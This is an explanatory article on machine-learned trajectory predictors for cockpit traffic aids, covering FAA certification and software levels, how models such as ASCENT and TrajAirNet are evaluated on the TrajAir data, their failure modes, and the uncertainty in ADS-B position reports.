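# Machine-Learned Traffic Prediction in the Cockpit: Runtime Checks, Uncertainty and Design for Error

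## Traffic aids in the cockpit and how avionics are approved

A traffic aid is a cockpit instrument that helps a pilot find other aircraft and keep clear of them. Established aids use a straight-line forecast, which assumes that the other aircraft will keep its present speed, heading and vertical rate. Some newer designs use a learned predictor, a model trained on recorded flights to predict the other aircraft's future positions. Unlike a straight-line forecast, it can anticipate a turn, but it can also predict a turn that does not happen. Nobody can prove in advance that a given forecast is right.

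For example, two light aircraft are arriving at an airfield with no control tower. Pilots there organise themselves by flying a rectangular circuit with the runway along one long side. The opposite long side is the downwind leg, which both pilots intend to join. The pilot's own aircraft, the ownship, approaches that leg from outside the rectangle, while the other, the intruder, crosses over the runway and approaches it from inside. If the intruder turns promptly onto the leg, it will be half a mile ahead and the ownship can follow it, but if it flies on for another fifteen seconds, the two paths will meet. The ownship's learned predictor displays a path for the intruder that curves onto the downwind leg. Most aircraft at this field do turn there, but the intruder's pilot is a visitor who flies farther out before turning.

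### What the pilot already has

Pilots rely primarily on eyesight to avoid other traffic. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for small aeroplanes, *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), they remain responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft, and traffic information on a screen is not an approved substitute. However, an aircraft on a collision course is easy to miss because it hardly moves across the windscreen.

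At a field without a tower, pilots announce on a shared radio frequency where they are and what they are about to do. A call conveys the other pilot's intentions, which no sensor measures. It helps only if that pilot has a radio, has tuned it correctly and reports the right position.

Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) removes some of the guesswork. An aircraft with ADS-B transmits its own position, usually from satellite navigation, with codes for the quality of that position. A second aircraft with a receiver, which pilots call ADS-B In, can plot the transmissions on a display. The display does not show aircraft that aren't transmitting. Morast (2026), in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, says the display has a range of up to 180 nautical miles and updates every second, and reports that US lawmakers want to make it compulsory. He refers to "our trials" of the equipment,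 so he is not a disinterested source.

Airliners carry a stronger system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer air traffic control radar, and calculates range, bearing and altitude from the replies. It works without input from controllers on the ground. The simpler version, TCAS I, issues traffic advisories, alerts that help the pilot look for an intruder. US rules require it on turbine passenger aircraft with more than 10 and fewer than 31 seats, and some private aircraft have it too. TCAS II adds resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2014), a traffic advisory comes roughly 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, and a resolution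 advisory 15 to 35 seconds before. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the units coordinate complementary manoeuvres by data link so that the aircraft do not both climb.

The FAA's introductory booklet on TCAS II reports safety studies in which near mid-air collisions fell to less than a tenth of the number expected without the system. The studies also found that it would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. The protection depends on the intruder reporting its altitude accurately and not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advisory, and on the pilot responding in the way the logic was designed for. TCAS II gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. Probably neither of the two aircraft in the circuit has TCAS II, which is largely why people want to build a cheaper aid for them.

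### Detecting, forecasting, alerting, directing

People tend to use "collision avoidance" for four separate functions. Detection means establishing that an aircraft is there and where it is now. Forecasting means estimating where it will be in thirty or sixty seconds. Alerting means deciding that the situation deserves the pilot's attention and interrupting the pilot. Directing a manoeuvre means telling the pilot which way to go.

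A plain ADS-B display only detects traffic, and the pilot does the rest. TCAS I also makes a crude forecast and issues alerts based on it. TCAS II performs all four functions, though in the usual installation the pilot still moves the controls. The learned predictor in the traffic circuit uses positions from the ADS-B receiver to predict where aircraft will go, but does not detect them itself. Other machine-learned aids detect aircraft in a camera image but do not predict their paths.

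The functions fail differently. A faulty detector misses an aircraft or shows one that does not exist. A faulty forecast puts a real aircraft in the wrong future place. Faulty alerting produces alerts when no action is needed (nuisance alerts) and omits them when action is needed (missed alerts). A faulty direction can steer the ownship into an intruder that would have passed clear.

Pilots are also under more pressure to obey a resolution advisory than a curved line on a traffic display. Flight Safety Foundation quotes guidance that a crew which ignores a resolution advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". International standards call for the pilot to respond within five seconds, and Morast cites a study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly. Pilots don't have to obey the line on the display, but if it is wrong, a pilot in the circuit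 will probably still act on it, even without an alert, by slowing down to follow an aircraft that is not going to be in front.

### From intended function to software level

The approval of avionics, an aircraft's electronics, starts with the consequences of a failure, which determine how much proof is required. For large aeroplanes, the FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets the criteria, and the companion guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one accepted way to meet them. The 2011 guidance for small aeroplanes, which covers their rules through Amendment 23-62, follows much the same steps with less strict numerical criteria. Applicants may propose another method if they can persuade the regulator to accept it.

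The applicant first states the system's intended function, in enough detail for the FAA to judge whether the system suits the task the crew will use it for. For the aid in the circuit, the function might be to show the pilot where each nearby aircraft will probably be over the next sixty seconds, to help the pilot look for it. Helping the pilot decide when to turn would be a different function, with worse failures.

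The next step is a functional hazard assessment, a systematic search for failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, together with the circumstances that make it matter. For example, a pilot in the circuit seeing a wrong forecast and no warning is a failure condition, and a dead memory chip is one possible cause. The FAA also includes normal system responses to unusual outside factors, so the search has to cover cases in which nothing broke. This fits a learned predictor fairly well, because its forecast can be wrong in the circuit even when every component works as built.

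The applicant then grades each failure condition by severity, from "no safety effect" up to catastrophic. The same grading applies to optional equipment. In the FAA's example, a transponder, which the rules require, may cause only minor failure conditions, while an automatic flight system that no rule requires may cause far more severe ones. The applicant also has to consider failure conditions in combination, because those that look minor or major individually can be catastrophic together.

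The severity of a failure condition determines how often it is allowed to occur. The table compares the limits for large aeroplanes with those for the smallest class, typically aircraft with a single piston engine and a maximum weight of 6,000 pounds. The last two columns give the usual software level for the primary system.

| Severity | Typical effect | Large aeroplanes, per flight hour | Smallest class, per flight hour | Software level, large | Software level, smallest |
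|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | below 10⁻³ | D | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, significantly more work, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | below 10⁻⁴ | C | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to work reliably, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ or less | below 10⁻⁵ | B | C |
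| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | below 10⁻⁶ | A | C |

These are averages, calculated by dividing the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the fleet's whole life by the hours the fleet will fly. A rate of 10⁻⁹ means one expected occurrence in a billion flight hours, which a thousand airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would take over three centuries to accumulate. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

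The FAA derived the figure for the smallest aeroplanes from accident rates. It started from about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility for light single-engine aircraft, from operational and airframe-related causes. Aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of those, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, so each is allowed a tenth of that rate, or one per million hours. The FAA also relaxed the standard deliberately, because the airliner standard would have made new displays too expensive for small aircraft. It cites a demonstration programme in Alaska in which the tiered standard brought better equipment and fewer accidents. By this reasoning, a less thoroughly proven aid that many pilots can afford may do more good than a nearly perfect one that few will buy. Makers of machine-learned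 aids for light aircraft can make the same argument, and it is worth considering.

Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break at random, but a software mistake is present from the first flight and appears whenever the right input triggers it. A complex program also has too many possible states to test them all, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead, which requires more rigorous work from the developer when the possible effect of a failure is worse. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which according to NASA exists to produce software that "performs its intended function with a level of confidence in safety". Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety, and Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) lists objectives at each level for requirements,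 design, coding, traceability and verification. The level reflects how rigorously the developer worked, so Level A does not mean that anyone measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

### Why a blank screen and a wrong one get different grades

A display can fail by going blank or by showing something false. Engineers use the term "misleading information" for a wrong output that the equipment presents as valid. The small-aeroplane guidance grades the two failures separately for each instrument. For an aircraft flying on instruments, total loss of altitude information is hazardous, and misleading altitude is catastrophic. For a terrain warning system, loss is minor and misleading information is major, so the FAA tolerates a loss once in 1,000 hours but a misleading display only once in 10,000.

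The reason is how much the analysis can rely on the pilot. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify human error. Instead, the analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly if they can recognise the failure and the remedy does not overload them. The small-aeroplane guidance sets the probability of that correct response at one. The analyst can make this assumption when a traffic display goes blank, because the pilot will notice and look out of the window, but not when the display is wrong, because the pilot has no sign of the failure.

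The same guidance classifies the loss of traffic information as minor and misleading traffic information as anywhere from minor to major, depending on what the alert is for. These grades are a starting point for discussion with the regulator, and a particular design may receive a different one. If a forecasting aid were graded major, it would need level C software and fewer than one misleading display in 10,000 flight hours. Applying that limit requires a definition of "misleading", which is harder to set for a forecast than for a heading indicator. The FAA usually considers an undetected heading error of more than about 10 degrees hazardously misleading. A forecast of a position one minute ahead is always somewhat wrong, so someone has to decide how large the error must be, how close the intruder must be, and how long these conditions must last before the forecast counts as misleading.

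### Where a trained network falls out of the method

To build a learned predictor, a developer collects many recorded tracks and cuts them into examples, each pairing a stretch of past flight with what the aircraft did next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which may number in the millions, in small steps until its outputs are close to the recorded continuations. The developer keeps some tracks out of training and runs the finished model on them to see whether it generalises, meaning that it also predicts well for tracks that were not used in training. This is a fair test for flights similar to those in the recordings. If all the tracks came from busy airports with control towers, a low error rate is weak evidence that the model will predict well for a visiting aircraft that joins the circuit wide at a grass strip.

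A neural network does not fit DO-178C even if the developer freezes its parameters before installation. AVweb's *AI in Avionics* attributes the poor fit to systems that keep learning, so that the software in flight comes to differ from the software that was certified. Freezing the parameters prevents this, and the same input can then be made to give the same output every time.

Conventional approval relies on tracing. The developer refines each requirement into more detailed ones, writes code for those, tests the code against them and records the links. An inspector can then trace any requirement to its code and test, and any line of code back to the requirement that called for it. A line that no requirement called for is a sign of unintended behaviour. The chain needs to start with what Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls an actionable specification.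 This gives a starting condition ψ and a required result φ, and a system S is correct if, whenever it runs from a state where ψ holds, it finishes in a state where φ holds. Anyone who can write down φ can also use it to tell when the system has misbehaved.

The program that runs a network passes this inspection fairly easily, because it just multiplies, adds, applies a simple function and repeats. But the parameters determine the behaviour that matters, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. As Goodloe puts it, "the data is the algorithm". For the most critical software, DO-178C also requires tests that produce every possible outcome of every decision in the code. A network has few such branches, so tests can cover them all and reveal almost nothing. Testers have instead tried checking that every artificial neuron becomes active at least once, but Goodloe finds this easy to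 achieve and not very meaningful.

His standard example is a classifier of bird pictures, because it is hard to say what the specification of a hummingbird would be. In forecasting, the recording shows where the aircraft went, so every test case comes with its answer, but that answer can't serve as a requirement. Two aircraft can fly identical tracks to the same point on the downwind leg, after which one turns and the other continues. No rule that predicts a single future position from past positions can be right about both. A developer can instead set a statistical requirement, for instance that aircraft turn up inside the forecast region in a stated share of cases, and use sampling to show that the system meets it.

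An error rate that looks low in sampled tests can still be far above what the severity scale allows. An aid that updates every second makes 3,600 forecasts an hour for each intruder. If one in a thousand is badly wrong, that is three or four an hour, against an allowance of one misleading display in 10,000 hours. Most of those errors would do no harm, because the intruder is far away or the next update corrects the line. Even so, the two figures differ by about four orders of magnitude, and better training alone is unlikely to close the gap.

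Goodloe does not rule out machine learning in aircraft. Mathematical proof works for small networks and narrow properties, though it scales badly. Some tasks have actionable specifications because engineers had already solved them by conventional means, and collision avoidance logic is one of his examples. Where nobody can specify the learned component, developers may still be able to specify what the rest of the system must guarantee. For example, a developer who cannot specify where the visitor in the circuit will turn can still write, trace and test a requirement that the aid never removes from the screen an aircraft whose ADS-B position puts it within a mile.

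## How a learned model forecasts another aircraft's path, and where it fails

### The error of a straight line

A learned predictor has to beat the straight-line forecast, which becomes inaccurate when an aircraft turns. If an intruder flying at 100 knots (51 metres per second) begins a turn of 3 degrees per second, it follows a circle with a radius of 980 m. After 30 seconds it has turned through 90 degrees and is 980 m ahead of the point where the turn began and 980 m to the side. A straight-line forecast made just before the turn puts it 1,540 m ahead and not to the side, an error of 1.1 km.

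For a speed v and a turn rate ω in radians per second, the error after t seconds is

e(t) = (v/ω) √[(ωt − sin ωt)² + (1 − cos ωt)²]

For short times the error is about ½vωt², so doubling the time roughly quadruples it, from 130 m after 10 seconds to 520 m after 20. If the pilot levels the wings after turning 90 degrees and then flies straight, the original forecast is off by 3.3 km one minute after the turn began.

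The aid recalculates every second, so the line swings round once the aircraft is turning, but nothing in the intruder's speed or heading beforehand shows that a turn is coming. A forecast that assumes constant turn rate as well as constant speed works during the turn. However, it continues round the circle after the pilot has levelled the wings, and 30 seconds later it is wrong by the same 1.1 km.

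*Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction with Conditional Flow Matching* points out that a straight-line forecast may also indicate a high risk of collision when the aircraft was going to turn as part of its standard path. Past tracks can help distinguish these false alarms from real risks, because they show where aircraft on that path usually turn.

### From eleven seconds of track to five candidate paths

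Much of the published work on airfields without a tower uses recordings from a single airport. For *Predicting Like A Pilot*, Patrikar, Moon and colleagues (2021) put an ADS-B receiver at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport in Pennsylvania, which has one runway and left-hand circuits in both directions. They collected 111 days of traffic between September 2020 and April 2021. They discarded positions above 6,000 feet or more than 5 km from the runway, interpolated the rest to one position per second, and added wind data. They published the result as the TrajAir dataset, along with TrajAirNet, a predictor that accounts for wind and nearby aircraft.

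*ASCENT* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) describes a newer predictor for the same task. The model forecasts one aircraft at a time, using only that aircraft's track, which consists of eleven ADS-B positions, one per second, each with an altitude. It has no information about wind or other traffic.

The program first shifts and rotates the track so that the latest position is at the origin and the aircraft points along a fixed axis, using the heading and climb angle calculated from the last two positions. After this normalisation, a left turn has the same shape wherever it happened and whichever way the aircraft was facing, so the model can learn from all left turns together. However, normalisation also removes the aircraft's position relative to the runway, which largely determines what it will do next. ASCENT therefore also takes the original position, heading and climb angle as a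 separate input.

An attention encoder then processes the eleven normalised positions. Attention weighs each position against all the others, so a slight change of heading three seconds ago can count for more than ten seconds of level flight. The encoder condenses the track into 128 numbers and combines them with the aircraft's location and direction.

ASCENT produces five different futures from one summary by using five more lists of 128 numbers, which Prutsch and colleagues call mode queries. These are set during training and are then the same for every aircraft. The program adds each list to the summary and passes the sum through small networks. They output a speed, a heading and a climb angle for every ten seconds of the next two minutes, and a score for the whole path. The program then uses simple geometry to convert the speeds, headings and climb angles into positions, and rotates these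 back onto the map.

The five candidates differ because, for each recorded flight, training adjusts only the candidate closest to the path the aircraft actually flew and raises its score. Over time, one candidate may come to represent landing and another departing. If training adjusted all five towards every recorded path, they would tend to settle on a compromise. Where half the aircraft turn and half fly straight on, that compromise would run between the two routes, where no aircraft flies.

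The whole calculation takes less than 20 milliseconds for 32 aircraft on a data-centre graphics processor, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using it.

### What the 0.58 km figure measures

The usual tests measure the distance between predicted and actual positions, both as an average along the whole path and at the end of the two minutes. The table gives the means over four one-week samples from TrajAir.

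| Method | Paths it may offer | Average error along the path | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1.86 km | 4.21 km |
| Copy of the most similar recorded track | 1 | 2.76 km | 2.49 km |
| TrajAirNet | 5 | 0.78 km | 1.55 km |
| ASCENT | 5 | 0.35 km | 0.58 km |

ASCENT's reported final error is seven times smaller than the straight-line forecast's, but the two errors are calculated differently. When a model predicts five candidate paths, the test counts only the error of the one closest to the actual path, while the straight-line forecast has only one path to count. Researchers call this best-of-k scoring, where k is the number of candidates. A pilot in flight does not know which candidate will turn out to be closest.

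In the circuit from the previous section, suppose ASCENT gives a score of 0.7 to a path on which the intruder turns promptly onto the downwind leg, and 0.08 to one on which it flies on for fifteen seconds before turning. The visiting pilot does the latter. Once the aircraft has settled on the leg, the first path is off by 770 m sideways and 770 m lengthwise, a straight-line distance of 1.1 km. The test counts only the tiny error of the second path. Prutsch and colleagues leave paths that score below 0.1 out of their illustrations for clarity. A cockpit display that did the same would hide the correct path, but the model would still get credit for it in the test.

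Allowing a model more candidate paths improves its score, and a model that predicted enough widely scattered paths would score almost perfectly but be useless to a pilot. With twenty candidates and a 40-second history, ASCENT's final error on the full dataset is 0.26 km, compared with 0.49 km with five candidates and an 11-second history. The longer history may account for some of the gain, but Prutsch and colleagues say that allowing twenty candidates naturally lowers the errors.

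Best-of-k scoring is reasonable because identical tracks can have different continuations, and it measures how close the best candidate came to the real path. This also matters for a program that checks all five candidates for conflicts, although such a program may raise alerts about four paths that nobody flies. For a display that draws one line, the error of the highest-scored candidate matters, but none of the ASCENT tables gives it. That error can't be lower than 0.58 km. The scores also aren't necessarily probabilities, so a path with a score of 0.7 need not be right seven times in ten.

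The second row of the table gives some idea of how accurate a single guess can be. Patrikar and colleagues found the recorded track most similar to the current one and copied its continuation. This cut the final error by about 40% compared with the straight line, although it did worse along the way. Knowing how aircraft usually fly at one airfield evidently helps a lot. ASCENT's best guess probably beats the straight line at Butler too, but by less than a factor of seven.

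The choice of flights may also favour the learned models. Patrikar and colleagues cut the recordings into 131-second sequences (11 seconds of history and 120 of future) in which the same aircraft are present throughout. At 100 knots, an aircraft that leaves the runway in a straight line is more than 5 km away after 97 seconds, so it will often drop out of the sample, while one that turns and stays in the circuit remains. A sample with many turning aircraft puts forecasts that can't predict turns at a disadvantage.

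Averages also hide the worst cases. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Trajectory Learning with High Temporal Resolution in Terminal Airspace*, Xiang and Chen tested their predictor on the same four weeks, with about 15,000 cases. The mean final error was between 1.26 and 1.69 km depending on the week, but the largest errors were between 6.8 and 8.8 km, even though this test also counted only the best of five attempts. An aircraft at 100 knots covers 6.2 km in two minutes, so assuming it had stopped would give a smaller error than those forecasts. In one case the forecast altitude was wrong by an average of 5.5 km along the path, although no aircraft in the dataset flew above 6,000 feet (1.8 km). The forecast therefore put the aircraft either about three times higher than any real one or far below ground. ASCENT's mean error is less than half of Xiang and Chen's, and its largest errors may be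 smaller too, but its tables list only means.

Xiang and Chen conclude that their predictions are not accurate enough for tasks such as keeping aircraft apart at short notice. They add that most aircraft in TrajAir follow the same flight plan, so a model trained on it is likely to do well only there.

### Farther from the runway, and at other airports

Prutsch and colleagues tested part of this worry on TartanAviation, a larger dataset from overlapping sites. Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues (2025) describe the dataset in *Image, speech, and ADS-B trajectory datasets for terminal airspace operations*. It has 381 days of ADS-B recordings from Butler and 280 from Allegheny County Airport, which has a control tower. The Butler tracks that Prutsch and colleagues used extend farther from the runway than TrajAir's 5 km. The dataset paper gives a nominal 5 km limit for TartanAviation too, but Prutsch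 and colleagues say the processed tracks have no such limit, and their results support this.

ASCENT's final error roughly doubled when it was trained only on TrajAir and tested on two subsets of the wider Butler recordings, reaching 1.25 km on one and 1.19 km on the other. Without the tracks that went beyond TrajAir's radius, the error fell back to 0.58 and 0.60 km. When the model was trained on the wider recordings and tested on TrajAir, the error was 0.57 km. The airport, runway and local habits were the same throughout, and the model did badly on the distant tracks because its training data contained none.

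Distances beyond 5 km matter for a traffic aid. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 100 knots each and meet at the end of ASCENT's two-minute horizon, they start 12 km apart. If they meet near the airfield, at least one starts outside the radius that TrajAir covers.

The model may have trained on some of the test flights, because TartanAviation's recordings at Butler begin on the same day as TrajAir's. This makes the recovery to 0.6 km weaker evidence, though repeated flights probably did not lower the error much. The test subset from the first and last quarters of the files should contain most of any overlap, and its error is nearly the same as that of the subset from the middle.

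None of these tests applies a model trained at one airport to traffic at another. Prutsch and colleagues got good results at Allegheny County, but with a model trained on that airport's own traffic. ASCENT receives no map, so it has to learn where the runway is from aircraft positions in the training data. They list transfer to other airports as a limitation and expect the model to need further training before use elsewhere. An experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Removing the input for place and direction raised one version's final error from 0.60 to 0.98 km. At another airport, the model would still receive that input but would relate it to the original airport's runway, which could be worse than having no position at all.

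One possible remedy is to give the model a map. *DESCENT* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) predicts the movements of aircraft and vehicles on the ground at ten US airports, using the layout of runways and taxiways as input. The model's map follows connected segments outward from the aircraft and includes the full length of any runway they reach, because an aircraft waiting at the threshold may be several kilometres away within a minute. A straight-line forecast would predict that it stays where it is. But taxiing aircraft have to stay on the pavement, whereas a pilot in flight can choose where to turn onto the downwind leg. Prutsch and colleagues consider ground and airborne prediction too different for a model of one to be applied directly to the other.

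The evaluation of DESCENT also reports separate results for aircraft near possible conflict points. These aircraft accelerate and brake more than a random sample, which includes many stationary aircraft. TrajAir's published tests don't score such cases separately, so they don't show whether the forecasts are good when two aircraft are about to come into conflict.

### AirCue and the fourfold claim

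Unlike the research models, which run on recordings, AirCue, a commercial product from the American company Metron, runs on live data. Metron says AirCue uses deep learning to forecast flights from similar past flights and their surroundings, and that it is tuned for airspace below 20,000 feet. AirCue gets aircraft positions from the FAA's System Wide Information Management network, which distributes flight data on the ground, so a pilot would need a data link to the ground to use it, unlike a predictor fed by the ownship's receiver.

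AirCue draws a three-dimensional region around each forecast position to show how much flights typically vary. It calculates the probability of a near miss from these regions and alerts the user to likely conflicts. A separate function raises an alert when a flight path looks abnormal. This complements the conflict alerts because forecasts based on similar past flights are least reliable when an aircraft behaves unlike any of them.

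Metron's chief executive, Van Gurley, gives the best-known figure for AirCue's accuracy in a December 2026 press release by Brightline Interactive (2026), which is supplying Metron with software to combine the forecasts with other airspace data. He says that around New York, AirCue's predictions "were four times more accurate at three minutes out" than projections that assume a straight path at constant speed and altitude. Military Aerospace's *Brightline and Metron to integrate AI-based air traffic prediction technology* repeats the figure and attributes it to Metron.

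The claim is plausible. TrajAirNet's final error is 2.7 times smaller than the straight line's, and ASCENT's is seven times smaller, although both benefit from best-of-five scoring. But the release does not define accuracy or give the number of flights or the error in kilometres. A ratio alone is little help in judging whether a forecast is usable. If an airliner at 250 knots turns 90 degrees immediately after the forecast, the straight-line forecast is off by about 30 km three minutes later, and a quarter of that is still 7.5 km. Most errors will be smaller, but a buyer would need to know by how much.

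Metron's other evidence has similar gaps. Metron's *AirCue* (2024) reports fewer missed alerts and earlier conflict warnings in a case study at the New York approach control facility, but gives no numbers. The Metron product page shows a near miss that AirCue would have predicted much sooner because it anticipated a left turn. One example chosen after the event can't show how often AirCue predicts left turns that don't happen. No independent test of the product appears to have been published.

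### Six kinds of failure

It helps to sort a learned predictor's failures by cause and to ask, for each one, whether a straight-line forecast would have been more accurate.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What the learned predictor is likely to show | The straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar airport | The runway and circuit are not where they were in training | Turns where nobody turns | No worse than anywhere else |
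| Changed procedures | Pilots fly a new pattern | The old pattern, for every aircraft | No worse than before |
| Rare manoeuvre | The training data contain few examples | The common manoeuvre | Wrong if the manoeuvre is a turn |
| Emergency | The training data contain almost no examples | A normal circuit | Right while the aircraft flies straight |
| Aircraft without ADS-B | No position arrives | Nothing | Nothing |
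| Stale data | The latest position is old | A path that starts in the wrong place | The same error at the start |

The airport and procedure failures, unlike the others, affect all traffic at once. Butler has left-hand circuits, and most turns in its recordings are to the left. If the airport switched to right-hand circuits, a model trained on those recordings would still predict left turns, and agreement between its forecasts for several aircraft would not be evidence that they were correct. According to Metron's *Aircraft Flight Analytics*, the company updates its models as normal behaviour changes. That is easier for a ground service than for approved avionics, where new parameters amount to new software and someone must show again that it is acceptable. Without updates, a model becomes less accurate as traffic changes, and the display may look no different.

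Rare manoeuvres are a problem even at the airport where the training data was collected. In one test scene from Patrikar and colleagues, an aircraft joined the circuit behind others, and its pilot flew a full turn to make more room. TrajAirNet predicted that the aircraft would join the circuit but not that it would make the turn. Such a turn is ordinary for a careful pilot, and it happens precisely when other aircraft are close. Prutsch and colleagues show a take-off in which all the candidate paths from a decoder like TrajAirNet's followed the usual circuit, but the aircraft went elsewhere. One of ASCENT's candidates followed the real path, but a pilot would still have had to know which candidate was right.

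There is hardly any evidence of how well the model predicts an aircraft's path in an emergency. A pilot whose engine has failed may cut across the circuit straight to the runway, and 111 days of data from a small airport may not include such a flight. None of the TrajAir tests scores emergencies separately. The model has no category for them, so it will probably treat an emergency as whichever normal manoeuvre the aircraft's last eleven seconds of flight most resemble.

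Missing and stale data affect any forecast, however good the model. In the United States, ground stations can partly fill the gap by broadcasting radar-measured positions for aircraft without ADS-B. The receiver at Butler picked up these broadcasts, so TrajAir includes some aircraft that did not transmit their own position. If radar doesn't detect an aircraft without ADS-B, the aircraft is missing from the display, and the pilot may assume the airspace is clear. Its absence can also make forecasts for the displayed aircraft less accurate. For example, when a pilot extends the downwind leg to follow an aircraft that is missing from the data, the model has no information that explains the longer leg.

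Stale data are harder to notice, because the aid still draws a path. At 100 knots an aircraft moves about 260 m in five seconds, so a forecast that treats a five-second-old position as current is wrong by that much from the start. Small position errors can also matter, because ASCENT takes the heading from the last two positions. At this speed they are only 51 m apart, so if one is 10 m off to the side, the heading is wrong by 11 degrees. The network may be able to compensate by using the nine earlier positions. *The Evolution and Taxonomy of Deep Learning Models for Aircraft Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review of 46 studies, describes one model trained with added noise to help it cope better with noisy or missing data.

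The TrajAir tests can't show how much of a problem this is in flight, because Patrikar and colleagues filled gaps in the recordings by interpolating between the positions before and after each gap. In the cockpit, the later position has not arrived yet, so the model has to work from a rougher track than any in those tests.

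## Stating the uncertainty of a predicted position

A forecast position can be wrong for three reasons. The measurement of the intruder's current position is inexact, its pilot's next action is unknown, and the model may have been trained on too few similar flights. A better satellite receiver reduces the first error and more training data reduces the last, but neither removes the uncertainty about whether a pilot in the circuit is about to turn.

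Researchers usually call the model's own lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty and everything else aleatoric uncertainty. *AeroCast* (2026), which describes a predictor for flying obstacles that do not broadcast their position, counts measurement noise and variable behaviour as aleatoric because more data would not remove them. But the division between the two depends on the model's inputs. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) describes a model that takes the pilot's intention from radio calls as well as the track. For a model with only the track, whether an aircraft will turn onto the downwind leg is partly a matter of chance, but a radio call can remove much of that uncertainty.

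Uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge is the hardest to measure, because the model learns the spread of its forecasts from the same data as the forecasts. A model trained at Butler can produce a small uncertainty region at an airport for which it has no data. One remedy is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several models separately and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. The aid then has to run every model for each forecast. Jia, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aligned Epistemic Uncertainty for Onboard UAV Trajectory Prediction*, use a single model to predict drone trajectories. It checks how common the current track's internal features were in training and gives a larger uncertainty where they were rare. In a simulated scenario with hard manoeuvres and long gaps in the data, 92% of trajectories survived by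 their safety measure, against 45% with an ensemble of five.

Both methods can still miss a change of procedure, because an aircraft's track may resemble the training data until the aircraft turns the other way, and every model in an ensemble was trained on the old circuit.

### The ADS-B quality codes

The intruder's transmission includes codes for the uncertainty of its present position, so the aid does not have to estimate it. The US minimum values are in eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, and the FAA's *AC 20-165B* (2015) explains the codes to installers. Transport Canada's *Certification of Automatic Dependent Surveillance Broadcast (ADS-B)* (2026) still compares its own guidance with that circular.

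| Code | What it gives | US minimum | Meaning of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) | Radius within which the reported horizontal position is correct with 95% probability | 8 | Under 92.6 m |
| Navigation Accuracy Category for Velocity (NACv) | Bound on the error in horizontal velocity | 1 | Under 10 m/s |
| Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) | Containment radius around the reported position | 7 | Under 370.4 m |
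| Source Integrity Level (SIL) | Chance that the aircraft is outside the NIC radius without a warning, if its avionics are working | 3 | 10⁻⁷ or less, per hour or per sample |
| System Design Assurance (SDA) | Chance that a malfunction transmits false or misleading information | 2 | 10⁻⁵ or less per flight hour |

NACp describes ordinary accuracy. A value of 8 means that the error exceeds 93 m in at most 5% of cases, but does not indicate by how much. NIC and SIL cover the rare large errors. Together, their minimum values limit the chance of an unannounced error of more than 370 m to one in ten million. NACp is enough for an aid that draws an aircraft symbol, but an aid that has to rule out a collision needs NIC and SIL.

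The one-in-ten-million figure applies only if the avionics have no undetected fault. SDA covers such faults and allows a probability a hundred times higher, when both are measured per hour. This limit is still stricter than the usual one for a major failure condition in the smallest aeroplanes. The FAA does not extend the relief given to those aeroplanes to ADS-B transmitters, because other aircraft or air traffic control may be relying on the position.

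The codes have gaps that matter to a forecasting aid. No code gives the accuracy of the vertical rate, so the aid cannot determine how accurate a reported climb is. A transmitter may take 10 seconds to broadcast a change in NACp and 12 seconds for NIC. In 12 seconds, an aircraft at 100 knots flies about 600 m with an outdated code. The codes can also drop to zero for a few seconds when part of the aircraft blocks the antenna. The FAA accepts this in test flights if each dropout lasts less than five seconds and dropouts affect no more than one position transmission in a thousand. An aid that removed an aircraft at the first zero would therefore sometimes remove aircraft whose equipment is sound. The minimum values apply only where ADS-B is compulsory, and many small airfields lie outside that airspace.

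A position is also out of date by the time it is sent. US rules allow up to 2.0 seconds between measurement and transmission, and the transmitter must correct for any delay beyond 0.6 seconds by extrapolating the position in a straight line. In an ordinary turn, extrapolating over 1.4 seconds causes an error of only about 3 m. The uncorrected 0.6 seconds matters more, because an aircraft flying at 100 knots travels 31 m in that time.

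### Intent outweighs sensor error within seconds

A pessimistic estimate of the sensor error simply adds these bounds together. For an aircraft at 100 knots that only just meets the US minimum values, the error after t seconds is

93 m + 31 m + (10 m/s) × t

After 30 seconds this comes to 424 m, of which 300 m is due to the velocity error. A straight-line forecast made just before a standard turn is off by 1,130 m after the same 30 seconds, nearly three times as much. The error from the unforeseen turn becomes the larger of the two after about 14 seconds.

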